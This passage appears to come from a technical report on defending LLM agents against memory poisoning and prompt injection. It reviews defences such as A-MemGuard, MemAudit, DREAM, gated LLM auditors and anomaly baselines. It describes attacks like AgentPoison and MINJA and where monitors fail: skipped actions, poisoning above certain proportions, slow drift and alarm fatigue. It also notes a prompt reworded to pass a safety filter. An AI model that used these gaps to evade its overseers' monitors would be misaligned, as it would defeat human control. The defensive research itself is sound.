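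Even with an accurate label, the system must still decide what the source has authority to change. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes PerMIT, a system that asks for confirmation of an exact value for use with a particular tool. Under a rule like this, the purchasing agent could save the new account number as unconfirmed and use it for payments only after the employee had approved it. The survey also describes MAPLE-Guard, which checks an entry again when it moves from private to shared memory, because a second agent may then use it for a different task.

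### Comparing the conclusions that entries lead to

Some entries look harmless until the agent applies them. A note to prioritise urgent-looking emails sounds sensible, but it helps an attacker who sends a phishing email. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, therefore test recalled entries against the current request:

1. The memory system returns the K most relevant entries. K was 4 in most of the tests.
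2. For each entry separately, the agent's model explains what the entry implies for the request. A-MemGuard reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
3. A-MemGuard compares the paths and drops any entry whose path differs too much from the rest.
4. It stores the rejected path as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard looks for lessons that resemble its plan, and makes the agent revise the plan if it finds any.

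In general form, path ρᵢ gets a divergence score

sᵢ = S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K})

and A-MemGuard drops the entry if sᵢ exceeds a threshold τ. One way to calculate the score is to convert each path into a list of numbers eᵢ and measure its distance from the average list ē:

sᵢ = 1 − cos(eᵢ, ē)

In a test on health records, at least 72% of attacks on this version succeeded at every threshold that Wei and colleagues tried. Their main experiments instead use a language model to read all the paths, write a consensus plan, and judge whether each path is consistent with it.

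Suppose the purchasing agent recalls three notes about payments to the supplier's old account and the false note about a new one. Three paths lead to the old account and one to the new, so A-MemGuard would probably drop the false note. It would probably also drop a true note if the supplier had changed banks, because the older entries would still outnumber it. If the agent recalled only the false note, A-MemGuard would have nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check in that situation and does not count the entry as safe. For a payment, the harness could respond to a skipped check by asking the employee.

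Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison, an attack that plants memory entries to be retrieved by a trigger phrase. They report that the defence cut attack success by over 95%, but on the health-record agent this figure applies only to the recall stage, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Between 6% and 36% of attacks still succeeded from start to finish, depending on the model and search method, compared with 100% without a defence. Accuracy on harmless queries fell in three of the four set-ups, by up to 12 percentage points.

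They also tested a simpler defence, an LLM auditor that reads the recalled entries together and removes manipulative or incoherent text. With the auditor, 72–100% of the same attacks succeeded. The auditor used about 8,000 tokens, A-MemGuard 7,800, and an agent with no defence 3,600, so A-MemGuard gave better protection with about the same number of tokens as the auditor.

A-MemGuard works better when it has more entries to compare. In one set-up, attack success fell from 42% with two recalled entries to 4% with eight. But this depends on most of the entries being sound, and Karamchandani and colleagues found that the check fails once poisoned entries form the consensus. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* checks the metadata of recalled entries for coordinated attacks that a comparison of their content would miss.

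### Finding the entry behind a harmful action

Sometimes a company discovers a poisoned entry only after it has caused harm. In the purchasing case, the real supplier asks why nobody has paid its invoice. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harmful event like this and works out which entries to remove.

MemAudit replays the event several times, leaving out one recalled entry each time. Let q be the request, y the harmful output, and y₋ₘ the output when entry m is missing. The attribution score is

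influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

where h measures harm. In the tests, h was 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. An entry therefore scores 1 if removing it prevents the harm. When there are several harmful events, MemAudit adds up the scores.

A structural score measures how badly an entry fits with the rest of the memory:

anomaly(m) = Σ w(m, n) × sim(m, n)

The sum covers the entries n that are close to m in meaning. sim(m, n) is their similarity, and w(m, n) measures how strongly they contradict each other, as judged by a small language model. MemAudit rescales both scores and combines them:

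suspicion(m) = 0.6 × influence(m) + 0.4 × anomaly(m)

It then removes the entries with the highest totals.

This example scores the false note and the three genuine ones, assuming that every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The value of w is 1 for two notes that give different accounts and 0 for two that agree. The false note contradicts three others, so its anomaly score is 2.7. Each genuine note contradicts only the false one and scores 0.9. Dividing by the largest score gives 1 for the false note and 0.33 for each genuine one. If the agent pays the old account when the false note is missing, the false note's influence is 1 and the others' is 0. The false note's total is 1, and each genuine note's is about 0.13.

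Now suppose that, after paying the thief, the agent saved a second note with the false account. Leaving out either false note no longer prevents the payment, because the other remains, so every entry has an influence of 0. Only the anomaly scores now distinguish the entries, giving totals of 0.4 for each false note and 0.27 for each genuine one. With a third false note, all six entries would have the same score. The copying that Yang and colleagues measured could therefore make MemAudit less reliable if the company takes a long time to notice the fraud.

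### Where removal stops working

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, an attack that poisons an agent's memory through ordinary requests. One test agent answered multiple-choice questions, and the other shopped on a simulated website. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the first agent's memory and 15% of the second's.

| Agent | Before removal | Replay score only | Structural score only | Both scores |
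|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 50–70% | 28–34% | 32–49% | 0–10% |
| Shopping | 80–83% | 46–48% | 45–50% | 0% |

The numbers are attack success rates for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. The 10% is for DeepSeek, though *MemAudit* reports 0% for the same case in another set of results. Removing the same number of entries at random had little effect.

The near-perfect results depend on how much weight each score gets. When the influence score's weight was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, between 19% and 40% of the attacks succeeded after removal. An operator would not know the best weight for its own agent in advance, so it should not expect an attack success rate near zero. The tests also measured only attack success, not how much useful memory the agent lost.

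MemAudit failed abruptly as the share of poisoned entries rose. With 25% of the question-answering memory poisoned, 40–70% of attacks still succeeded after removal, and with 50% poisoned, 90–100% did. For the shopping agent, the attack success rate rose from 0% with 15% of memory poisoned to at least 80% with 24% poisoned. Tan and colleagues explain that poisoned entries begin to support one another, so removing one has little effect and the rest no longer look unusual. When this happens, they suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning the whole store.

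MemAudit also works only if someone notices the harm and the event can be replayed. If the harness did not log which entries the agent recalled, an auditor can rerun the search, but the results may differ if the memory has changed since. A noisy measure of harm can cause MemAudit to flag the wrong entries.

### Lowering an entry's weight

If MemAudit deletes the wrong entry, the agent loses a useful record. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a method that keeps every entry but gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. The memory search ranks entries by this weight multiplied by their similarity to the request, so an entry with a low weight rarely reaches the agent. DREAM adjusts the weights between tasks and does not need an observed failure.

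DREAM assumes that poisoned entries are less stable than others under small disturbances. It adds random noise to an entry's embedding v, the list of numbers that the search uses, to get a noisy version v′. It then calculates

R = sim(v′, v) + p + exp(2 × (sim(v′, v) − 1))

where p is high if v′ remains much closer to v than to the average of all entries. An entry is suspicious if its R is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Its weight then shrinks in each round:

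new weight = old weight × exp(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − c)

Here s is the suspicion built up over earlier rounds, and c is a measure of how much the entry has contributed to successful tasks. Both range from 0 to 1. With the health-record settings (λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10), the weight of an entry with s = 0.5 and c = 0 falls from 1 to 0.09 in one round. If c is 0.9 instead, the weight falls only to 0.79.

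An entry recovers weight only if it passes the noise test and its c is above 0.5. Otherwise it decays, even if it was never suspicious, so a genuine account number that the agent seldom uses could lose weight. The thief's account could meanwhile gain a high c, because a payment to it looks like a completed task until the supplier complains. The noise test can't prevent this, since a false notice and an honest one with the same wording have the same embedding.

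Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with A-MemGuard and an LLM auditor, but not with MemAudit. The table shows attack success on a health-record agent.

| Defence | AgentPoison, GPT-5.4-mini | AgentPoison, Claude Haiku 4.5 | MINJA, GPT-5.4-mini | MINJA, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% | 91% | 63% |
| LLM auditor | 100% | 47% | 73% | 100% |
| A-MemGuard | 65% | 12% | 14% | 3% |
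| DREAM | 2% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

In the AgentPoison tests, the agent also answered more harmless queries correctly with DREAM than with A-MemGuard (85% against 74% on GPT-5.4-mini, and 75% against 71% on Claude Haiku 4.5). For a batch of ten queries, DREAM took 53% less time and used 38% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard. But on a question-answering agent running GPT-5.4-mini, 12% of the MINJA attacks got past DREAM, while the auditor stopped them all.

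DREAM kept attack success lower than the other defences as Liu and colleagues increased the number of poisoned entries from 4 to 64. But they did not vary the proportion of the memory that was poisoned, so the result does not show whether DREAM still works at the proportions where MemAudit fails.

Small changes in the settings had erratic effects. On the health-record agent, attack success was 2% with λ₀ at 0.6, 99% at 0.7 and 0.8, and below 1% at 0.9. The third term of R depends only on the first and so adds no information, yet removing it raised attack success from 2% to 77%. Removing both terms brought it back to 2%. Liu and colleagues do not explain these jumps, so a company would have to test DREAM on its own agent's memory before relying on it. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the noise test could try to write entries that pass it.

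### Repairing the supplier's details

Deleting or quarantining a false note about a bank account is safer than lowering its weight, because recalling it even once can cost the company a payment. The company would first stop the agent from making further payments, then replay the fraudulent one with a simulated payment tool. If the replay points to the false note, the harness can follow the note's provenance links back to the thief's email and forward to everything the agent derived from the note, such as a payment record or a monthly summary of supplier changes.

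The derived entries need checking too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes Zep Agent Skills, which links each part of a stored skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired. The purchasing agent's harness could likewise withdraw a summary that mentions the false account and keep the summary's other facts for later review.

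The employee can then confirm the correct account with the supplier and save it as a new entry that names the employee as its source. A final replay should include the database failure, because the agent relied on the false note only when it could not look up the account.

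## Deciding which actions receive a full audit

The more thorough checks on an agent are slow. AgentWatcher takes about eight seconds to examine one action, and AttriGuard nearly tripled the time one agent needed for a task. A company with hundreds of agents could hardly run such checks on every email they open. Staged monitoring reserves them for the actions most likely to need them. A gate, which takes little compute, checks every action and sends some to an LLM auditor. The auditor is a language model that reads part of the trace and judges whether the action is harmful.

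### The cost of rereading a run

An auditor can't judge a payment without the steps that led to it, so it has to reread much of the run for each new action. If it reads everything so far, auditing every action in a run of n steps means reading

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

steps in total. That comes to 55 for a run of 10 steps and 820 for a run of 40. A developer can slow this growth by giving the auditor only the latest records, but the cost is still high. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Eugene Zhang, Cheng-Yun King Yang and Dongyan Xu limited the records in this way, and auditing every action still took 47,800 tokens per run. At that rate, 5,050 runs of the purchasing agent would take about 241 million.

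A gate lowers the cost but also limits detection. If the harm in each attack lies in a single action, then

share of attacks caught = share the gate selects × share of those the auditor recognises

If the gate selects 90% of harmful actions for a full audit and the auditor detects 80% of those, the system catches 72% of all harmful actions. Even a perfect auditor could not raise this above 90%.

### Rules for single actions and for sequences

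Zhang, Yang and Xu's gate is ordinary code that checks each action before it runs. A single-event rule checks only the pending action, such as whether a shell command matches a pattern. A sequence rule also requires an earlier event in the trace. It might fire when an agent has read sensitive data and is about to send data out, or when a colleague's request precedes a destructive command. For the purchasing agent, a single-event rule could select every change to an account number, and a sequence rule could select every payment that follows such a change.

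When a rule fires, the monitor pauses the action while the auditor reads the task, a description of the rule and the agent's most recent records. These records cover the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and the data it exchanged with the outside world, and are stored in a log the agent cannot alter. The auditor answers "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" and cites the records that support its answer. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the monitor flags the run, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

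To save tokens, the monitor keeps the agent's own writing and other agents' messages in full but shortens ordinary tool output, such as web pages. This is risky because the attacker's text in an indirect prompt injection arrives in tool output. If the monitor cut off the supplier's email before the paragraph about the new account, the auditor would see the account number but not where it came from.

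*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) proposes more specific questions about a pending action: where its values came from, who has the authority to decide, whether the task calls for it, and what effect it would have. The thief's account details came from an email, and the employee, who has the authority to decide, has approved nothing.

### Letting a model rewrite the rules

Zhang, Yang and Xu did not write the final rules by hand. They started with a generic audit prompt and a single rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. An optimiser, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, then revised the rules and the prompt together. In each round it received statistics on how often the rules fired, along with examples of harmful runs the monitor had missed and harmless runs it had flagged. Its instructions were to describe general behaviour and not to copy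 file names or other details from the examples. The researchers accepted a revision only if it raised

J = TPR − FPR − λ × C/C₀

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. C is the average number of tokens spent on auditing a run, and C₀ is that average under the starting rules. λ sets the weight of token use relative to detection. At the paper's value of 0.1, reducing token use by half of C₀ counts as much as catching another 5% of the harmful runs.

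Five rounds on 80 runs raised the true-positive rate from 47.5% to 95.0% and the false-positive rate from 5.0% to 7.5%, while token use fell from 34,300 to 15,700 per run. J rose from

0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.325

to

0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3 = 0.829

J weights the two error rates equally, which suits a test set with as many harmful runs as harmless ones but would allow too many false alarms where attacks are rare. An operator could correct for this by multiplying FPR by a number greater than 1.

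### What the tuned gate caught and missed

The main test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. The harm comes from malicious requests or careless work, so the results are only indirect evidence about injected instructions. Zhang, Yang and Xu replayed published runs by four older models and kept those to which a coded check and an LLM judge gave the same safe or unsafe label. Leaving out the disputed runs probably made the test easier. The final test set had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, all on tasks held out from the optimiser. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also the auditor.

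| What the auditor read | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the starting gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved false alarms, but the monitor caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. The starting gate had sent the auditor almost as many actions as the full audit did, yet caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs. Much of the gain from tuning therefore probably came from the rewritten audit prompt and less from a better choice of actions.

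Only the full audit caught ten of the unsafe runs. In five of them, the gate had skipped the action that gave the run away:

- an upgrade to a software dependency;
- a call to a Python interface that was missing from the gate's keyword list;
- a final report, which no rule covered;
- in two runs, a browser click that the trace recorded only as an element number, so no rule could tell what the agent had clicked.

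The harness could record the text of the button, which would help with the clicks. In the other five runs, the gate selected the relevant actions, but the auditor's verdicts were too mild or too few to flag the run. The totals also imply that the tuned gate caught three unsafe runs that the full audit missed.

The flagging rule favours the full audit because an auditor that reads more actions has more chances to reach three suspicious verdicts. When only a malicious verdict could flag a run, the full audit caught 61.7% of the unsafe runs and the tuned gate caught 63.0%, so the full audit's lead came from counting suspicious verdicts. A company that installs a gate may need to lower the number of suspicious verdicts required to flag a run, and should test the change on its own runs.

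Zhang, Yang and Xu also simulated two multi-agent systems. In one, an outsider tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed. The gated monitor caught all 20 attacks, raised no alarms on 20 harmless runs and used over 80% fewer tokens than full auditing. The researchers say future tests should include harmless runs that involve sensitive operations. These are the difficult cases for the purchasing agent, whose normal work includes payments.

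### Many more false alarms on other data

Before the final test, Zhang, Yang and Xu tried the tuned monitor on 74 validation runs. It caught 78.0% of the unsafe runs but flagged 24.2% of the safe ones, twice the starting gate's rate. This is surprising because 32 of the 51 validation tasks had also appeared in the tuning data, though with different models doing them, whereas the test tasks were all new.

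False alarms occurred in 8 of 33 safe runs in validation and 4 of 68 in the test. These samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 13% to 41% for validation and 2% to 14% for the test. Five of the eight validation alarms came from the rule about three suspicious verdicts, because some harmless runs kept looking slightly suspicious. A company should therefore not plan its staffing around the 5.9% test rate, since its own agents might also do work that repeatedly looks slightly suspicious to the auditor.

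### When the auditor refuses to answer

Some detections came from the auditor's provider refusing to process requests. Anthropic's safety filters rejected 15 of the 347 requests that the tuned gate sent, apparently because of harmful content in the traces. In one case, the agent's task was to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds. Zhang, Yang and Xu replaced the audit instructions with a neutral request for a review, but the filter still rejected it. When they removed the word "silently", the request went through.

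They treated each refusal as a detection, a policy known as failing closed. Of the tuned monitor's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal alone. Without such detections, the true-positive rate would be at least 55.6% for the tuned monitor and at least 64.2% for the full audit. The rates could be higher because auditing stopped at the refusal, and a later action might have led to a verdict.

Refusals were a good sign of trouble in this test, since 14 of the 15 occurred in unsafe runs. But the company doesn't control them, and the provider could suddenly alter the monitor's detection rate by changing its filters. An outsider could also make the monitor stop the agent by putting alarming words in a harmless email. And a refusal comes without an explanation, so it gives an investigator little information.

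### A gate made from the user's request

A gate can also be specific to each task. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), a model reads the user's request before the agent starts. The model lists the tools the task should need, any details the request fixes, such as a named recipient, and any order the steps must follow. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with this plan in about 6 microseconds. Text in an email cannot add to the plan, because the model writes the plan using only the request and the list of available tools. If a call departs from the plan, a second model decides whether the task needs the call anyway, which takes about 3.6 seconds.

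On recorded AgentDojo runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o, the coded checks cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but they flagged at least one call in 40% of the harmless tasks. Shavit then exempted tools that only read the user's own data, such as mail and calendars, because an injected instruction to read something does no damage until the agent writes or sends something. Web page fetches were still audited, since an attacker can use the web address to send stolen data out. With this exemption and no rules about order, attack success was 4.3%, and 27.6% of the harmless tasks still had a flagged call. The second model reduced that share to 21.1% without clearing any of the flagged harmful calls.

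A much simpler defence, a filter in AgentDojo that has a model choose the tools for a task in advance, came close. By Shavit's count, it allowed 6.5% of attacks to succeed without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. All of these figures depend on the agent not finding another way to do the same thing after the monitor blocks a call. Shavit also tried a current agent, but no attack succeeded against it even without a defence, so the trial could not show whether the audit helps.

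Shavit's second model receives the agent's earlier calls but none of the tool results, so an attacker's email can reach it only through text that the agent copies into a call. Anthropic made a similar choice for its coding agent, Claude Code, where a classifier checks each action before it runs, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier first outputs a single token to allow or block the action, and reasons at length only if the token is to block.

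Hiding the tool results protects the auditor but removes evidence. An auditor that sees only the purchasing agent's calls would detect that the account number had changed, but not that the new number came from an email. The auditor that Zhang, Yang and Xu built can trace the number to its source, but it has to read whatever the thief wrote.

### Google's monitor for finished steps

Google sells a staged monitor, Agent Anomaly Detection, to companies that run agents on its cloud platform. It analyses logs in the background, so the agent never waits for it. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

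1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for unusual sessions.
2. A reasoning model reads the flagged sessions, decides whether each one is a threat and explains why.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

In *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) gives the example of an agent that can list a shop's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls may cause no error and break no rule, but the pattern is unusual. Counting the calls is enough to detect it, but deciding whether the user is checking stock or copying the company's data requires reading the conversation.

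The thief's attack might never reach the reasoning model, because it takes only one email, one changed record and one payment, so the number of calls and tokens could look normal. A company could close this gap with its own rule about changed accounts. According to Pogorelec, Google is working on detectors that customers can write in plain language, combine with fixed rules and test on past traffic.

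The built-in detectors cover tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and excessive use of resources. Google Cloud counts indirect prompt injection as a form of tool misuse. Memory poisoning, which has its own entry in the OWASP list, has no category here. Each finding includes a confidence score between 0 and 1, the detectors that fired, and links to the relevant parts of the trace.

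To use the service, a company must build its agent with Google's development kit, run it on Google's platform, and record traces that include the full prompts and responses. The purchasing agent's traces would contain suppliers' emails and bank details, so the company would have to protect the traces as carefully as the originals.

As of 7 December 2026, Agent Anomaly Detection was still in private preview, and customers had to request access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports results for one new detector of sessions that waste tokens. In simulated reviews of legal documents, Google caught 76% of deliberately wasteful sessions with the detector, up from 29%, with no extra false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. Neither Google's overview nor Pogorelec's two articles give a detection rate for hijacked agents.

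### Which actions can wait

The token detector runs about two minutes behind the conversation. That is soon enough to stop an agent from wasting tokens all afternoon, but too late to stop the purchasing agent, which can change an account number and send a payment within seconds. Whether a check can wait until after an action depends mainly on whether the company can undo the action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a scale that scores actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they do. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic used the scale to grade past sessions, but a company could also use one like it to decide which actions to hold.

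The choice can be put as a rough calculation. An audit before the action is worth its cost if

p × d × U > c

where p is the probability that the action serves an attacker, d is the chance that the audit recognises it, and U is the loss that the company could not recover if it found out later. The cost c includes the delay and the time that staff spend on false alarms. Suppose a payment would lose $20,000 for good, the audit recognises 70% of such attacks, and it costs $2 on average. The audit then pays for itself if more than about one payment in 7,000 is fraudulent. For reading an email, U is zero, because nothing is lost until the agent does something else.

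These invented rules apply the same reasoning to the purchasing agent.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email or look up an order | There is nothing to undo | Log the source and include it in a background check of the run |
| Open a link from an email | No, if the address carries data out | Full audit first, unless the site is on an approved list |
| Replace a supplier's account number | Yes, until the next payment | Full audit first, then the employee's approval |
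| Pay an unchanged account the amount on the order | Often not | Coded check first, then a background audit |
| Pay a changed account, or a different amount | Often not | Full audit first, then the employee's approval |
| Save a note | Yes, until a later session uses it | Save it as unconfirmed and audit it before the next session |

Most of the agent's work falls under the first and fourth rules, so only a few actions have to wait for a language model. Suppliers rarely change banks, so it is practical to audit every change of account. The coded check on payments should use the supplier records as they stood before the run.

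A company can also make an action easier to undo. If the payment system holds the day's payments until evening, a background audit has hours instead of seconds to find a problem. Google offers blocking controls alongside its background monitor. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe policies that allow or deny an agent's tool calls, and a setting that makes agents operating a computer ask for confirmation before financial transactions.

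An optimiser can learn from missed attacks only if someone finds them, and a company will find few if it never audits the actions its gate exempts. The company could send a small random sample of these actions to the auditor overnight, when nobody is waiting for the result.

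## Setting alarm thresholds and updating the baseline

Someone has to check every alarm, and when attacks are rare, most of those alarms come from harmless runs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyses this problem for ordinary computer networks. People tend to ignore the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are attacks, when they judge what an alarm means, so they expect far too many alarms to be real.

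### One real alarm in 82

If b is the base rate, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, then

share of alarms that are real = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Suppose a software provider runs the purchasing agent for thousands of companies. The agent handles 100,000 runs a day, and attackers hijack 100 of them. The provider's monitor has the same error rates as the tuned gate in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, 72.8% and 5.9%.

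| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked runs | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 5,894 | 94,006 | 99,900 |

Only one in 82 alarms (1.2%) is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 500 hours a day, or 62 people working eight-hour shifts. The daily total doesn't help identify attacks either, because the monitor would still raise 5,900 alarms on a day without any.

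Catching more attacks would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Catching all 100 hijacked runs at the same false-positive rate would raise it only to 1.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about eighty times lower, at about 0.07% (72.8 / 99,900).

Axelsson's example was a small computer site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded from these studies that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. An attacker can exploit this by sending junk that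 sets off alarms until the operator switches the detector off. Kloft and Laskov (2010) call this a red herring attack in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*.

Checking every alarm can be worth the money even when few are real. If each check takes five minutes of staff time and costs $5, the provider spends about $410 on 82 alarms to find one hijacked run, which is worthwhile if that run would lose $20,000. But this estimate holds only if staff read the eighty-second alarm as carefully as the first, and it leaves out the delay to thousands of legitimate payments.

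### Choosing a threshold

One practical way to set a threshold is to start from the number of alarms the staff can read. If a provider's staff can read 100 a day and its agents complete about 100,000 harmless runs a day, it can set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of scores from recent harmless runs, so that about 0.1% of harmless runs exceed it. The provider then has to measure how many known attacks score above the threshold. If very few do, it needs a better detector, because lowering the threshold would produce more alarms than the staff can read.

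A threshold this high depends on a few unusual runs. With 10,000 harmless runs to calibrate on, the ten highest scores determine it, and the actual false-positive rate could easily be between 0.05% and 0.17%, or 50 to 170 false alarms a day. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below 0.07%, the provider would need more than 4,000 harmless runs in a row without a false alarm, whereas the 5.9% figure comes from only 68 safe runs.

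Without this work, an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average can go off more often than expected. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% of harmless runs will exceed that limit, or 135 a day, but real measurements often have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, found this problem in a detector of unusual network traffic. The usual formula for its alarm limit assumed normally distributed errors, and it greatly underestimated how widely the errors spread in the version of the detector that they recommend. They switched to a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more common.

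False alarms on single actions add up over a run, so the false-alarm rate per run is higher than the rate per action. If a run contains 20 actions and the errors are independent, a provider that wants a false-alarm rate of 0.07% per run has to keep the rate below 0.004% per action.

### Asking for a second opinion

A second check can remove many false alarms. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the number of hijacked runs for each harmless one:

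odds after an alarm = odds before × TPR / FPR

The provider starts with odds of 100 to 99,900. With the rates above, each alarm from an independent check multiplies the odds by 12.3. The table shows the results if all the checks have the same error rates and the provider acts only when every check raises an alarm.

| Number of checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 5,894 | 1.2% |
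| 2 | 53 | 348 | 13% |
| 3 | 39 | 21 | 65% |

The price is that three checks in agreement miss 61 of the 100 hijacked runs.

Two checks are independent here if a harmless run that sets off the first is no more likely than any other harmless run to set off the second. Checks often don't meet this condition. An honest supplier that changes banks looks suspicious to anyone who reads the run, so two language models given the same records will probably both flag it. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 2,947 false alarms remain alongside 53 real ones, and only 1.8% of alarms are real.

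Two detectors that measure different things can each catch what the other misses. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found this with malicious software in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. To succeed, an altered malicious file had to pass a classifier and stay out of the 500 files that a second detector ranked as least like its training data, because analysts examined those by hand. One such detector, CADE, measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known group. When the researchers altered files heavily to get them past the classifier, the files ended up far from ordinary harmless ones, and fewer passed both checks. Another detector, Transcendent, used the distance to a boundary between harmless and malicious files. Heavy alterations could work well against it, because a file pushed far onto the harmless side counted as typical.

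When a supplier's bank account has changed, the most independent check is a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already had. The call uses nothing from the agent's run, so it can only go wrong for quite different reasons than a check that reads the run.

### An average that follows the agent's work

A threshold also goes out of date as the agent's work changes. The simplest adaptive baseline is a moving average. If x_t is the latest measurement and m_t is the updated average, then

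m_t = (1 − a) m_(t−1) + a × x_t

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest run gets. Suppose a purchasing agent averages 20 tool calls per run and a is 0.1. After a run with 30 calls, the new average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21. If every later run also has 30 calls, the average covers half the distance to 30 in about seven runs. With a at 0.01, this takes 69 runs. A large a means fewer false alarms after an honest change, but it also lets an attack become part of the baseline sooner.

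If the standard deviation is 3 calls and the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations, the limit starts at 29 calls. A jump to 40 would exceed it, but a small, steady increase would not. The cumulative-sum test is designed for that case:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the amounts by which successive runs exceed the average m plus an allowance k. A run below m + k reduces the sum, though never below zero, so ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out. A common choice for k is half the smallest increase worth detecting. Here, k is 1.5 and the alarm sounds when the sum passes 15.

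Now suppose a planted note makes the agent copy each week's invoices to an outside address, which adds about four calls to a run.

| Run | Tool calls | Alarm limit from the moving average | Moving average after the run | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 29.0 | 20.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 23 | 29.4 | 20.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 30.1 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 11.5 |
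| 6 | 24 | 30.6 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 26 | 30.8 | 22.2 | 18.5 |

No run comes near the limit, and the limit rises as the attacker's calls raise the moving average. The cumulative sum passes 15 on the seventh run, but only because m stays at 20. If the test used the moving average for m, the sum would grow more slowly and might never reach 15.

This test still has the base-rate problem. For independent, normally distributed counts, these settings give a false alarm about once in 930 runs, which is more than 100 a day across the provider's customers. The test is also slow for an agent that runs once a week, since seven runs take seven weeks. It would also miss the thief's original attack, which adds hardly any calls. Counting calls is better suited to leaks and other misuse that continues from run to run.

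### A new model, a new tool or an attack

Machine-learning researchers use the term "concept drift" for a lasting change in the data a detector reads. An agent's behaviour can drift for many legitimate reasons. A new model may look up each order twice instead of once. A new tool may replace three calls with one. The company may ask the agent to check delivery notes as well as invoices, or it may receive more invoices in December.

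Rubinstein and colleagues point out that a detector can't tell harmless drift from deliberate poisoning of its data using the measurements alone. The traffic in their six-month record of a real network drifted so much that the original detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, so they tested gradual poisoning on simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern.

The operator therefore needs evidence from outside the baseline. They can test a new model directly by replaying a fixed set of old tasks with old inputs and simulated tools. If the new model makes 24 calls where the old one made 20, the model change explains the increase. An attacker's email cannot have contributed, because the inputs are the same. If the new model still makes 20 calls, the cause is more likely to be in the recent inputs or the agent's memory.

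Seeing which runs have changed also helps. A model update should affect most customers from the hour of its release, whereas a poisoned email affects only agents that read it. If the extra calls occur only in runs that involve the packaging supplier, that supplier's messages are a likely cause. Four extra order lookups are also much less worrying than four emails to an unknown address. None of this is conclusive, because an attacker who reads the provider's release notes could start on the day of an update.

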